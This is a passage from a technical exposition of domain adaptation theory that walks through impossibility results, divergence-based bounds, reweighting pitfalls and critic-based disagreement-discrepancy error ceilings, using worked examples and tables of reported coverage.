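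The learner's output also depends on which examples it draws. For every possible draw, the error is at least 0.5 under at least one of the labellings, so under one of them an error that large has a probability of at least 0.5, however many examples the learner draws. The theorem covers every H with a finite VC dimension over infinitely many inputs, including linear classifiers. For instance, two very large samples from one continuous distribution share no inputs, but any disagreement set contains almost the same fraction of each. The same argument applies if one sample is the source and the other is the target.

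H contains a perfect target classifier under both labellings, so the failure does not come from a poor choice of H. The labellings differ in λ, which is 0.999 if the target labels are all 1 and 0 if they are all 0. Assuming that λ is small therefore rules out the all-1 labelling and makes it safe to label everything 0.

The example also shows how weak the covariate shift assumption can be in practice. Two samples of reviews will hardly ever contain the same text. When they don't, any labels on them are consistent with covariate shift, so a user could not detect a violation even with target labels.

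### When reweighting helps and when it harms

Reweighting the source examples to resemble the target is the most common way to use unlabelled target inputs. Ben-David and colleagues analyse a version that Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh proposed in 2009. It chooses weights that minimise the HΔH-divergence between the weighted source sample and the target sample. The learner then minimises its error on the weighted source sample.

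Let the source be uniform on [0, 1], with label 1 below 0.7, label 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and label 1 above 0.9. No threshold labels every source point correctly. The best one for the source is 0.7, which is wrong only above 0.9, so its source error is 0.1. The target is uniform on [0.9, 1]. Reweighting puts nearly all the weight on source points above 0.9, which all have label 1, so the learner moves its threshold to 1. The table shows the outcome for two possible labellings of the target.

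| Target labels | λ | Half the divergence | Target error without reweighting | Target error with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| All 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

Reweighting turns total failure into complete success in one case and does the reverse in the other. A user could not tell which case applies from the values of λ and the divergence before reweighting, and λ is slightly lower in the case where reweighting fails. The bound explains the failure, because λ depends on the source distribution, which reweighting changes. If the target labels are all 0, reweighting reduces the divergence to almost zero but raises λ from 0.1 to about 1, because the weighted source examples all have the opposite label to their target neighbours.

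Reweighting is still reliable under covariate shift if the source covers the target, as it does in the all-1 case. In the all-0 case, the labelling rule above 0.9 differs between the domains, so covariate shift does not hold. Ben-David and colleagues restore it for their theorem by placing source and target on alternating points above 0.9, so that the domains share no inputs there. The learner then gets identical data in both cases, and its two possible target errors again add up to 1. Covariate shift with a small λ is therefore not enough either, since λ is small in both cases and can be made as small as desired by narrowing the stretches above 0.7.

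Requiring the source distribution to give every target input nonzero probability would not help much by itself. If all the target inputs together had a probability of one in a billion under the source distribution, a million source examples would almost certainly include none of them.

### Labelling rules where the source has no inputs

Inputs that occur in only one domain are also a problem for the bounds. The first bound in the previous section contains the smaller of two averages of |f_S − f_T|, one over source inputs and one over target inputs. The average over target inputs depends on f_S at inputs that may never occur in the source. Chen and Xia prove that such an average can be arbitrary, because the source distribution does not constrain f_S outside its support.

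In the example with odd and even points, f_S can be 0 or 1 at the even points without affecting any source example, so the average difference over target inputs can be anything from 0 to 1. The average difference over source inputs can vary just as much, depending on f_T at the odd points. The bound with the variation divergence is correct for every choice, but it has no single value, and no sample of source data could determine one. The bound with λ avoids this problem because its two errors compare a classifier with source labels on source inputs and with target labels on target inputs.

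Chen and Xia mainly criticise a bound that Han Zhao and colleagues published in 2019. It keeps the average difference between the labelling functions but replaces the variation divergence with a distance based on disagreement sets. Chen and Xia state the bound for any hypothesis class, which creates a further problem. Suppose f_S and f_T both label odd points 0 and even points 1. They never differ, so the bound on the target error of the classifier that labels everything 0 would be at most 0.002, but that error is actually 1. The step from source inputs to target inputs is valid if the labelling function belongs to H, but here H contains only threshold classifiers, and none of them alternates in this way. Without some such condition, covariate shift and a small divergence would be enough for adaptation, which the impossibility theorem rules out.

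The replacement that Chen and Xia propose pairs source inputs with target inputs. They use entropic optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move the source's probability onto the target's, where the cost is the distance moved plus a small penalty, with weight β, that spreads the pairing out. The total cost, S_Cov, is their measure of the change in the inputs. Their measure of the change in labelling, S_Cpt, is the average difference between the source labels at x_S and the target labels at x_T over all pairs (x_S, x_T) in this plan. It uses each labelling function only on its own domain's inputs, so it has a definite value whenever β is positive, whether the supports overlap or not. Their bound is

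$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + L_h L'_\ell\, S_{Cov} + L_\ell\, S_{Cpt}$$

L_h limits how fast the classifier's output can change with the input, L_ℓ limits how fast the loss can change with the true label, and L′_ℓ limits how fast the loss can change with the output. A hard threshold jumps from 0 to 1, so the bound is useful only for classifiers whose output changes gradually or not at all.

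The classifier that labels everything 0 has L_h = 0, so the new bound can be tried on the odd and even points. With absolute loss, L_ℓ is 1. If the target labels are all 1, every pair consists of a source point labelled 0 and a target point labelled 1, so S_Cpt is 1 and the bound is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. If the target labels are all 0, the bound is 0. Both values equal the classifier's target error. But the labelled source data and unlabelled target data are the same in both cases, so no procedure could compute S_Cpt from them. Chen and Xia's estimator compares the labels of paired sample points, so it requires labelled target examples.

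Their bound therefore makes the change in labelling well defined, but the impossibility theorems still apply to it. The bound can help diagnose a failure once target labels are available. For example, Chen and Xia attribute poor predictions on unfamiliar enzyme families mostly to changes in labelling. However, this diagnosis depends on how they define such a change. The odd and even points satisfy covariate shift in the usual sense, because one rule labels both domains, yet S_Cpt reaches its maximum of 1 when the target labels are all 1.

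### Natural data and smooth labels

One reply to the theorems is that natural data do not look like this, since the label of a photograph does not switch back and forth with every imperceptible change in brightness. Ben-David and colleagues take it as obvious that adaptation works in practice. They conclude that researchers should look for assumptions that an expert on the data could judge and that are strong enough to support a guarantee. The theorems show that the covariate shift assumption is too weak to do this, but they do not predict that a given classifier will fail.

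Another way to avoid the worst case is to assign each labelling a probability. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) does this with a probability distribution over possible true classifiers, updated on the observed samples. The remaining uncertainty about the target labels, measured as an entropy, gives a lower limit on the error of any learner. If the all-1 and all-0 labellings of the even points are equally probable beforehand, they remain equally probable after the data are observed, and every learner has an average error of 50%. If the all-1 labelling has a probability of 1%, labelling everything 0 has an average error of 1%. However, someone has to supply these probabilities, and the samples cannot confirm them where the labellings predict the same data.

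A more direct way to exclude alternating labels is to assume a margin, for example that inputs with different labels are always at least 0.01 apart. Every even point is 0.0005 from an odd point labelled 0, so it must have the label 0 too. For labels of 0 and 1, this assumption amounts to a Lipschitz condition on the labelling function, which limits how much the label can change per unit of distance. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, calls the condition unrealistically optimistic, because it holds only if the data fall into well-separated clusters that each have a single label. Whether it holds also depends on how distance is measured, since two photographs of different animals can be close in pixel values. Even when the condition holds, it doesn't determine the labels of points more than 0.01 from the source data.

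Urner, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David proposed a weaker condition in 2011, probabilistic Lipschitzness, which allows some inputs to lie close to a differently labelled one. For labels of 0 and 1, the probability of drawing an input that has a differently labelled point within a distance of 1/L must be at most φ(L), a function that the user has to specify. If φ(L) falls quickly as L grows, the boundaries between classes lie in regions with few inputs. In the reweighting example, this condition would favour the all-1 labelling, and reweighting would be the right choice, because the nearest source points all have the label 1. With alternating points, the all-0 labelling would give every target input a differently labelled neighbour.

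### Overlapping support

Smoothness helps only where labelled source data are nearby, so guarantees based on it also require some overlap. Ben-David measures overlap by the weight ratio C, the smallest ratio of a region's source probability to its target probability. When C is computed over individual inputs, a value of 1/2 means the source produces each target input at least half as often as the target does. Under covariate shift, the target error is then at most the source error divided by C, so a learner that can reduce its source error to zero needs no target data. But if the source error cannot go below 10% and C is 0.1, this bound allows a target error of 100%.

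Overlap is also uncommon in practice. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) states that in many high-dimensional problems, the source typically does not cover the target.

When the source error cannot go to zero, overlap may be of little use without smoothness. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved this even for a learner who knows a very small class that contains a perfect target classifier. In a simple case, the source is uniform over a finite set of inputs, half labelled 1 and half labelled 0 in no particular pattern. The target is uniform over either the inputs labelled 1 or those labelled 0, and the learner knows this but not which. C is 1/2, covariate shift holds, and H needs only two classifiers, "always 1" and "always 0", one of which makes no target errors. To choose between them, the learner has to find a target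 input that also occurs in its labelled source sample. Until then, it has no evidence about which label the target inputs have.

Samples start to share inputs only when their size approaches the square root of the number of possible inputs. In Ben-David and Urner's theorem, no algorithm can succeed if the source and target samples together contain fewer than

$$\sqrt{(1-2(\varepsilon+\delta))\,|X|}$$

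inputs, where |X| is the number of possible inputs and ε + δ is below 1/2. With ε and δ both at 0.1, a million possible inputs require at least 775 examples, which is easily affordable. For reviews described by the presence or absence of 1,600 words, the minimum is about 5 × 10²⁴⁰. Ben-David and Urner also found settings where a sample only a little larger than such a minimum is sufficient. Most of it can consist of unlabelled target inputs, and the number of labelled source examples then depends on the VC dimension in the usual way. This reduces the cost of labelling, but the total still grows with the number of possible inputs.

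### Combining smoothness and overlap

With both smoothness and overlap, a very simple method has a guarantee that does not depend on the number of possible inputs. It gives each target input the label of its nearest neighbour among the source examples. For inputs in a k-dimensional unit cube, m labelled source examples and covariate shift, Ben-David's slides give this bound on its average target error, for any L:

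$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T(h_{NN})] \le 2\,\text{opt}_T + \varphi(L) + 4L\,\frac{\sqrt{k}}{C}\,m^{-1/(k+1)}$$

opt_T is the lowest target error that any classifier could achieve, which is zero if the labels are not random. φ(L) covers inputs that are close to an input with a different label. The last term covers target inputs whose nearest source example is too far away, and it shrinks as the source sample grows. Here the weight ratio C has to be positive only over a chosen family of regions, rather than for every input.

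Because of the exponent 1/(k + 1), this guarantee requires a very large number of source examples. Suppose the target is uniform on [0, 1], the label changes once, at 0.5, and C is 1/2. An input is within 1/L of the boundary with probability 2/L, so φ(L) = 2/L. With the best choice of L, the bound falls to 0.1 at about 41 million source examples. In ten dimensions, with a flat boundary through the middle of the cube, reaching 0.1 takes about 2 × 10⁴⁷ examples. The figure of 41 million is far too pessimistic, since the nearest-neighbour method would usually have an error well below 1% with 1,000 source examples. The growth with dimension is more realistic, because halving the typical distance to the nearest source example in k dimensions takes about 2^k times as many examples.

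The nearest-neighbour method uses the target inputs only when it has to label them. Training also needs them if the final classifier must come from a particular class, for instance because it has to be fast or easy to interpret. In Ben-David's example, the source is uniform over a cube and the classifiers are linear, with boundaries that pass through the centre. Many of these classifiers have about the same source error but make their mistakes in different places, so the best one for the target depends on where the target inputs are concentrated. A learner can give each input in a target sample the label of its nearest source neighbour, then train the linear classifier on that sample. Errors in these labels carry over into training, so the guarantee for the linear classifier depends on the same assumptions about smoothness and overlap.

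## Versions of the bound that can be computed for neural networks

The bound of Ben-David and colleagues applies to neural networks as well as to thresholds, but for a large network its upper limit on target error is usually 1 or more. Later researchers revised the bound in several steps until it gave useful values for image classifiers. The impossibility theorems still apply to these revised bounds, so even the most successful one depends on an assumption that nobody can check without target labels.

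### Why large networks reach the maximum divergence

One cause is memorisation. The smallest Qwen model computes 1,024 numbers for each text, and linear classifiers on these numbers can split almost any set of 1,025 texts into two groups in every possible way. With 500 reviews from each domain, some linear classifier therefore assigns every review to the correct domain. The divergence between the samples is then 2, its maximum, as it would be even if both samples came from the same domain. A full network has millions of adjustable weights and can separate much larger samples in the same way.

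Measuring the divergence on held-out inputs removes the effect of memorisation, but large networks also detect real differences unrelated to the label. For example, if only the old camera prints the date on its photographs, a large network can use the date to tell the two cameras apart. Some pair of networks will then agree on every photograph from the old camera and disagree on every photograph from the new one. Half the HΔH-divergence is therefore 1, and the upper bound on the target error is the source error plus 1 plus λ.

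The bound becomes uninformative well before the divergence reaches its maximum. If the best domain classifier built from a disagreement set is correct 95% of the time, half the divergence is 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.9, so the bound is at least 0.9. Even if the source error and λ are both zero, the bound is below 0.5 only when that domain classifier is correct less than 75% of the time. Choosing a smaller H lowers the divergence, but λ is large if no classifier in H works well on both domains, which may happen when H is small.

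### Comparing with the best classifier of each domain

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, generalised the divergence to losses other than the error rate. Their discrepancy distance is

$$\text{disc}_L(D_S, D_T) = \max_{h,h'\in H}\,\big|L_S(h,h') - L_T(h,h')\big|$$

where L_S(h, h′) is the average loss between the outputs of h and h′ on source inputs, and L_T(h, h′) is the same for target inputs. With the error rate as the loss, this is exactly half the HΔH-divergence. The definition also covers predictions of a number, such as a star rating. For example, let H contain the functions wx with w between 0.4 and 0.5, and let x be uniform on [0, 1] in the source and on [1, 2] in the target. Two such functions differ on average by 0.5|w − w′| on the source and 1.5|w − w′| on the target. With absolute error as the loss, the discrepancy is therefore 0.1, although the domains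 have no inputs in common.

They also replaced the joint error. Let h_S be the best classifier in H for the source and h_T the best for the target. For the error rate, their bound is

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_T(h_T) + \varepsilon_S(h, h_S) + \varepsilon_S(h_S, h_T) + \text{disc}(D_S, D_T)$$

The bound follows because the target error of h is at most the target error of h_T plus the disagreement between h and h_T on target inputs. Measuring that disagreement on source inputs instead changes it by at most the discrepancy. On source inputs, h and h_T can disagree only where h disagrees with h_S or h_S disagrees with h_T. The same proof works for any symmetric loss that obeys the triangle inequality, such as absolute error. Squared error does not obey it, because the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, while the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. Mansour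 and colleagues proved separate results for squared error.

In the earlier case of two identical domains and a best classifier with an error of 10%, the new bound lowers the ceiling from 30% to 10%, because h, h_S and h_T are all the same classifier. But the new bound can also be looser than the old one. Suppose H contains two classifiers, A with a source error of 0 and a target error of 0.01, and B with a source error of 0.5 and a target error of 0. They disagree on half of the source inputs and 1% of the target inputs, so the discrepancy is 0.49. For A, the old ceiling is 0 + 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.50, and the new one is 0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.49 = 0.99.

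Neither version helps for large networks, because both use the same divergence. Mansour and colleagues replaced the VC dimension in the sampling term with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels on the given sample. This makes the term smaller for many classes. But if a network can fit every labelling of both samples, its complexity by their definition is at least 1 on each, and the sampling term is at least 4 even with their better constant.

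### Fixing the classifier under test

The HΔH-divergence compares every pair of classifiers in H, but a user usually wants to know about one classifier that is already trained. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, therefore fixed one member of the pair. Their disparity discrepancy for a given classifier h is

$$d_{h,H}(D_S, D_T) = \sup_{h'\in H}\,[\varepsilon_T(h,h') - \varepsilon_S(h,h')]$$

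The earlier proof still works with d_{h,H} in place of half the HΔH-divergence, because h is known and only the ideal joint classifier h* is unknown. The new distance is never larger than the term it replaces. It also counts only pairs of classifiers that disagree more on the target than on the source, which is the direction that matters for the target error.

The disparity discrepancy gives a lower ceiling in the earlier threshold example, where the source was on [0, 1], the target was on [2, 3] and the learned threshold was 0.62. One of the two thresholds is now fixed at 0.62, so the other must be at least 3 for them to disagree on every target input. They then also disagree on the 38% of source inputs above 0.62. The disparity discrepancy is therefore 1 − 0.38 = 0.62, compared with 1 for half the HΔH-divergence, and the ceiling falls from 1.02 to 0.64.

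*PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022) empirically compares the two kinds of distance. The kind that depends on the given classifier was usually better at ranking pairs of samples by how much the error differed between them. The paper also gives upper limits on λ, many of them large, so they do not support the common assumption that λ is negligible.

Zhang and colleagues also took account of how confident a classifier is. A network gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin for a class is half the difference between its score and the highest score among the other classes. Their margin loss is 1 if the margin for the correct class is zero or negative, 0 if the margin is at least ρ, and 1 − margin/ρ in between. If the scores are 3 for "cow" and 1 for "camel", the margin for "cow" is 1. With ρ = 4, a correctly labelled cow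 then still has a loss of 0.75. The margin disparity discrepancy (MDD) uses this loss to measure how far an auxiliary network f′ departs from the labels that the given network f predicts:

$$d^{(\rho)}_{f,F} = \sup_{f'\in F}\,[\text{disp}^{(\rho)}_T(f',f) - \text{disp}^{(\rho)}_S(f',f)]$$

Here F is the class of scoring functions, and disp is the average margin loss of f′ when the predictions of f serve as the correct labels. The target error of f is at most its margin loss on the source, plus the MDD, plus the smallest sum of source and target margin losses that any single function in F achieves.

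This bound covers any number of classes and matches the way people train networks, but it has not given a useful upper limit on target error. Zhang and colleagues measured the MDD on Office-31, which has 4,652 pictures of 31 kinds of objects. Their source was photographs from a digital SLR camera, and their target was pictures from Amazon's website. When they trained only the auxiliary network, without aligning the two domains' features, the MDD reached its maximum of 1 shortly after training began. With so few images, the auxiliary network may have memorised some of the differences, but an MDD of 1 makes the bound uninformative either way. The sampling terms are also very large. With 31 classes and ρ = log 4, the margin that worked best in their experiments, one term multiplies a Rademacher complexity by about 1,390. Zhang and colleagues used the MDD mainly by minimising it during training,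 which is a form of adversarial alignment.

### Training a critic to disagree

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, obtained ceilings well below 1 for deep networks. Their disagreement discrepancy is the difference inside the disparity discrepancy, for one particular pair of classifiers:

$$\Delta(h,c) = \varepsilon_T(h,c) - \varepsilon_S(h,c)$$

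They assume that a single labelling function f is correct in both domains. Putting f in place of c gives an exact equation, ε_T(h) = ε_S(h) + Δ(h, f), because the disagreement between h and the true labels is the error of h. The only unknown on the right is Δ(h, f). Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with Δ(h, c), where c is a critic: a second classifier that they train to agree with h on source inputs and to disagree with it on target inputs. The assumption is that the critic's gap is at least as large as that of the true labels:

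$$\Delta(h,f) \le \Delta(h,c)$$

They reason that the critic was trained to make h fail, whereas the true labels were not chosen for that purpose. If the true labels were the worst possible, h would be wrong on every target input, which practically never happens. The critics are linear classifiers that take as input either the network's representation or its logits, the final scores for each class. Earlier experiments had suggested that a linear classifier on such a representation can come close to the true labels even after a large shift. If that is so, some linear critic should have a gap at least as large as the true one.

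Training the critic takes three steps. The user labels all source and target inputs with the predictions of h. The critic then learns to match these predictions on source inputs, using the usual cross-entropy loss, and to avoid them on target inputs. For the second task, Rosenfeld and Garg designed a disagreement loss. If y is the class that h predicts, c(x)_y is the critic's score for it and c̄(x) is the average of its other scores, the loss is

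$$\ell_{dis} = \frac{1}{\log 2}\,\log\big(1 + \exp(c(x)_y - \bar c(x))\big)$$

The loss is large when the critic scores the class that h predicts higher than the others. It is convex in the scores, which makes it easier to minimise, and it is at least 1 wherever the critic agrees with h. An earlier method reversed the sign of the cross-entropy loss. The reversed loss has no lower limit, so a critic can make it very low by disagreeing extremely strongly on a few inputs while agreeing on most others. Finally, the user trains several critics from different starting points and keeps the one with the largest gap on held-out data.

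With n_S held-out source examples and n_T held-out target inputs, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the assumption is true:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \hat\varepsilon_S(h) + \hat\Delta(h,c) + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S n_T}}$$

The hats mark measured values. Suppose h has a source error of 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source inputs and 30% of target inputs. With 5,000 held-out inputs from each domain and δ = 0.01, the last term, which accounts for sampling error, is 0.048, so the bound is 0.05 + 0.28 + 0.048 = 0.378. The sampling term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound was 9.7 for 5,000 inputs and linear classifiers on 1,600 features. The new term is much smaller because it covers one critic instead of every disagreement set in H, so Hoeffding's inequality is enough and the term doesn't depend on the VC dimension.

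The method depends on an assumption about the critic, which can fail. On the odd and even points of the impossibility theorem, let h label everything 0 and let the target labels all be 1. No threshold critic has a gap above 0.001, but the true gap is 1, so the ceiling is close to 0 even though h is wrong on every target input. The method also fails if the labelling rule changes. In the example with the word "small", the inputs have the same distribution in both domains, so every critic has a gap of 0. Apart from the sampling term, the ceiling is the source error of 20%, but the target error is 55%.

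### How often the ceiling held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image data sets, with shifts such as from photographs to sketches, from one group of hospitals to another, and from older satellite images to newer ones. They trained networks on source data alone and with several adaptation methods, then checked the ceilings against the target labels. For networks trained without domain-adversarial training, which makes the two domains hard to tell apart in the representation, the ceiling held in 98.9% of cases when the critic used logits, and its average distance from the true error was 0.150. When the critic used the full representation, the ceiling held in every case, but the average distance was 0.281.

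Methods that predict the target error from a network's confidence were closer to the true error on average than the critic, but they predicted too low an error much more often. Average thresholded confidence was within 0.067 of the true error on average, but its prediction was too low in 70% of cases. Users can correct for this by adding a constant learned from other data sets. With a constant chosen to make 95% of its predictions high enough, the method had the same average distance as the critic, 0.150, and 94.4% of its predictions were high enough. The critic's main advantage was that it failed by less. When its predictions were too low, they were off by 0.1 percentage points on average, compared with 8.8 for the corrected method.

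After domain-adversarial training, the ceiling with logits held in only 75% of cases, a drop Rosenfeld and Garg had expected. A critic with gap Δ can serve as a domain classifier that assigns an input to the source if the critic agrees with h, and to the target otherwise. With equally many inputs from each domain, this classifier is right with probability (1 + Δ)/2, or 64% for a gap of 0.28. Training a representation so that no domain classifier succeeds therefore also keeps the critic's gap small, whether or not the target error falls.

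The sampling term adds some slack, so the ceiling can hold even when the assumption is false, and the assumption may have been true in fewer than the 98.9% of cases where the ceiling held. Without this term, the ceiling based on logits held in only 75.6% of cases, and where it failed it was too low by 7.2 percentage points on average. Sampling noise could account for some of these failures, because a few target sets were small, the smallest with 68 inputs. For shifts with at least 500 target inputs, Rosenfeld and Garg also used the target labels to look for near-certain proof of the assumption. They found it for 55.7% of the shifts with the full representation and 25.7% with logits. The remaining shifts are undecided, and they found no proof in any experiment that the assumption was false.

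The result also depends on what information the critic can use. As critics were given fewer principal components of the representation (the directions in which it varies most), the ceilings fell and eventually failed for a large share of shifts. A user facing a new shift therefore has to trust that logits are enough because they were enough for these data sets. Critics with too little information also took longer to learn to agree with h on the source, which provides a warning sign that doesn't require target labels.

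### Where the domains overlap

Mishra and Liu (2025) point out in *ODD* that the critic's training objective conflicts with itself on inputs that are common in both domains. The loss penalizes the critic for agreeing with h on such an input when it comes from the target sample, and for disagreeing when it comes from the source sample. If a group of inputs makes up 20% of each domain, disagreeing on all of it changes the gap by 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. In their experiments, this conflict produced critics that disagreed with h more than necessary, which made the ceilings higher than they needed to be.

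The correction, overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy (ODD), starts with a domain classifier that estimates how likely each input is to come from the target. Training then multiplies each target input's disagreement loss by this probability, so an input that occurs only in the target keeps its full weight and one that looks like source data gets little weight. Source inputs all keep their full weight, so the critic learns mostly to agree with h where the domains overlap.

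This also requires assuming that the overlap contributes no more to the target error than to the source error. Mishra and Liu argue for this on the grounds that h was trained on plenty of data there. But they define the overlap as the region where both densities exceed some minimum, and the target density can still be much higher than the source density. In the camera example, bright photographs add 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 to the source error and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 to the target error. If the minimum is low enough for all photographs to count as overlap, the ceiling is the source error of 8.5% plus the sampling term, while the target error is 33%. The weights used in practice are less extreme. A good domain classifier would give a bright photograph a probability of 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89 of coming from the new camera, so the critic would still learn to disagree on most bright photographs.

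Mishra and Liu repeated the comparison on almost all of the same image data sets and added CivilComments, a collection of online comments. The table shows their results for networks without domain-adversarial training:

| Critic's inputs | Method | Ceiling held | Average distance from true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | Original critic | 98.9% | 0.153 |
| Logits | ODD | 93.4% | 0.119 |
| Representation | Original critic | 100% | 0.284 |
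| Representation | ODD | 98.9% | 0.254 |

ODD gave tighter ceilings that held less often. Its coverage (the share of cases in which the ceiling held) exceeded only that of the confidence-based methods, which was 10% to 29%. With logits, the ceiling failed in 6.6% of cases, although with δ = 0.01 the theorem allows only 1% if its assumptions are true. Mishra and Liu suspect that the domain classifier sometimes overestimated the overlap. They also note that ODD does not improve the bound for a given critic. It tightens the ceiling only by choosing a critic with a smaller gap, which is also more likely to be below the true gap.

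### Pretrained models

Most of the image networks in these tests were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the CivilComments test used the language model BERT. The critic method therefore already works for classifiers built on pretrained models. It needs only their representations or scores, and no information about the pretraining data. Mishra and Liu leave large language models that write free text to future work. Disagreement and overlap would need new definitions for those models.

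None of these bounds explains why pretraining helps. A classifier built on FinBERT did far better than one built on the smallest Qwen model when both were trained on the same reviews and tested on the same financial news. In the theory, the two models define different hypothesis classes, each with its own divergence and λ. The bounds do not predict how these values change with more pretraining data.

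Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, argue that existing domain adaptation theory is not enough to analyse the error of pretrained models. They object to bounds based on density ratios, which often treat the true ratio as known, and to bounds based on distances between inputs. Both kinds can become infinite when the source and target supports differ greatly. The distance terms in discrepancy bounds have a fixed maximum for classification, so they cannot become infinite, but with a large network they often reach that maximum.

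Fukuchi and colleagues are mainly concerned with how many labelled target examples a pretrained model needs. Earlier theories typically limit the error by an expression of the form

$$m^{-\alpha} + n^{-\beta}$$

where m is the number of pretraining examples, n is the number of labelled target examples, and α and β are fixed. Suppose both exponents are 1/2. With a million pretraining examples and 100 target examples, the limit is 0.001 + 0.1. A hundred times more pretraining data reduces it only from 0.101 to 0.1001, and going much lower takes more target examples. In experiments, however, larger pretrained models need fewer target examples to reach the same performance.

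Their own theory divides the pretrained model into an early part that computes features and a late part that computes the output, and inserts a small trainable function, the adapter, between them. They assume that some adapter makes the whole model nearly correct on the target. For example, clip-art pictures of beds might be arranged in feature space like photographs of beds, but rotated and shifted, so the adapter would only have to learn the rotation and shift. If more pretraining makes a simpler adapter sufficient, the exponent on n improves as m grows. Ignoring constants, raising the exponent from 0.5 to 0.6 would reduce the number of target examples needed for a limit of 0.1 from 100 to about 46. In their experiments with image networks and with language models that they extended to images, larger pretrained models worked with shallower adapters.

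This result applies to regression with labelled target data and describes how fast the error falls as the amount of data grows. It does not give an upper bound on the error of a particular classifier, so it does not replace the critic method when there are no target labels.

### What each bound requires

All the bounds in the table except the last use labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs.

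| Bound | What else it needs | What it assumes without a test | Values below 1 for deep networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-David and colleagues | The pair of classifiers in H whose disagreement changes most | λ is small | Usually not, because the divergence is at or near its maximum |
| Mansour and colleagues | The same pair, for a chosen loss | The best source and target classifiers agree on source inputs, and the best target classifier has a low error | Usually not, for the same reason |
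| Zhang and colleagues | The trained network and the auxiliary network that departs from it most | One scoring function has a small margin loss on both domains | None reported; the MDD reached 1 without alignment |
| Rosenfeld and Garg | A trained critic and held-out data | The labelling rule is the same in both domains, and the critic's gap is at least as large as the true one | Yes; with logits, 0.150 from the true error on average, and valid in 98.9% of cases |
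| Mishra and Liu | A critic, held-out data and a domain classifier | The same labelling rule, a large enough gap outside the overlap, and no more error from the overlap in the target than in the source | Yes; with logits, 0.119 from the true error on average, and valid in 93.4% of cases |
| Fukuchi and colleagues | A pretrained model and labelled target data | A simple adapter makes the model nearly correct on the target | Not applicable; it gives a rate for predicting numbers |

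## The argument from low-density regions

The bounds limit how often a classifier can be wrong in the target domain, but they do not locate its errors. Another line of argument does, by considering how much training data lies around each target input. It has three premises:

1. Domain-variant features place many target inputs where the source density is low.
2. Training barely constrains the classifier's output where the source density is low.
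3. The output there is often wrong.

No single paper appears to state the whole argument, which combines parts from several works. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) comes closest. It describes a network trained to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. Two rules fit these photographs equally well. One identifies the animal, and the other does so when the pixel is red but swaps "cat" and "dog" when it is yellow. A network can represent either rule about equally easily, and the swapping rule is always wrong on photographs with a yellow pixel. The training labels therefore don't determine the answer when a feature takes a value it never had in training. But Aaronson and colleagues also remark that nobody seriously expects practical systems to fail in such a case. Their example supports the first two premises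 and shows only that the third can be true.

The 2023 thesis *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* assumes the converse, that a classifier can generalise to new fonts or speakers if the training data cover the range of the underlying domain features.

### Target error as weighted source error

Let S(x, y) and T(x, y) be the source and target densities of an input x together with its label y. For a single classifier h, an equation that Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015) use in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* becomes

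$$\varepsilon_T(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\left[\frac{T(x,y)}{S(x,y)}\,\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]\right] + \Pr\nolimits_{(x,y)\sim T}\big[(x,y)\notin \text{supp}(S)\ \text{and}\ h(x)\neq y\big]$$

where 1[h(x) ≠ y] is 1 if h is wrong and 0 if it is right. The expectation is the source error with each mistake weighted by the density ratio. The remaining term is the error on target examples outside the source support.

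The ratio depends only on the input if the labelling rule is the same in both domains, as it was for the two cameras. If the rule changes, even a familiar input can have a large ratio. In the example with the word "small", a negative review containing the word had a probability of 0.05 in the source and 0.4 in the target, a ratio of 8, although reviews containing the word were equally common in both domains. The low-density argument concerns unfamiliar inputs, so it does not cover such errors.

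Suppose one region of inputs has 0.1% of the source probability and 30% of the target probability, and a classifier misclassifies every input in the region and 2% of inputs elsewhere. Its source error is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.02, or about 2.1%. The density ratio is 300 in the region and about 0.7 elsewhere, so the target error is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 31.4%. If the classifier got the whole region right, its source error would be 2.0% and its target error 1.4%, which are lower by 0.1 and 30 percentage points. A source test set of 10,000 examples would contain about ten from the region, and the measured error would have a standard deviation of 0.14 points, so the test could not reliably distinguish the two classifiers.

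Training minimises the average loss on source data, and fitting the region lowers that average very little. A network can still learn the region, since a million source examples would include about 1,000 from there, which may be plenty. Once the network fits everything else, those examples supply a growing part of the gradient. Aaronson and colleagues prove a theorem about how many source examples are enough. It applies when some classifier in H is always right and the learner finds one that fits its whole sample. If every region with a target probability of at least ε has a source probability at least r times as large, the number of source examples that guarantees a target error below ε grows by a factor of about 1/r. Here r is 1/300, so the guarantee takes at least 300 times as many examples as it would without a shift, and no number is enough where the source density is zero.

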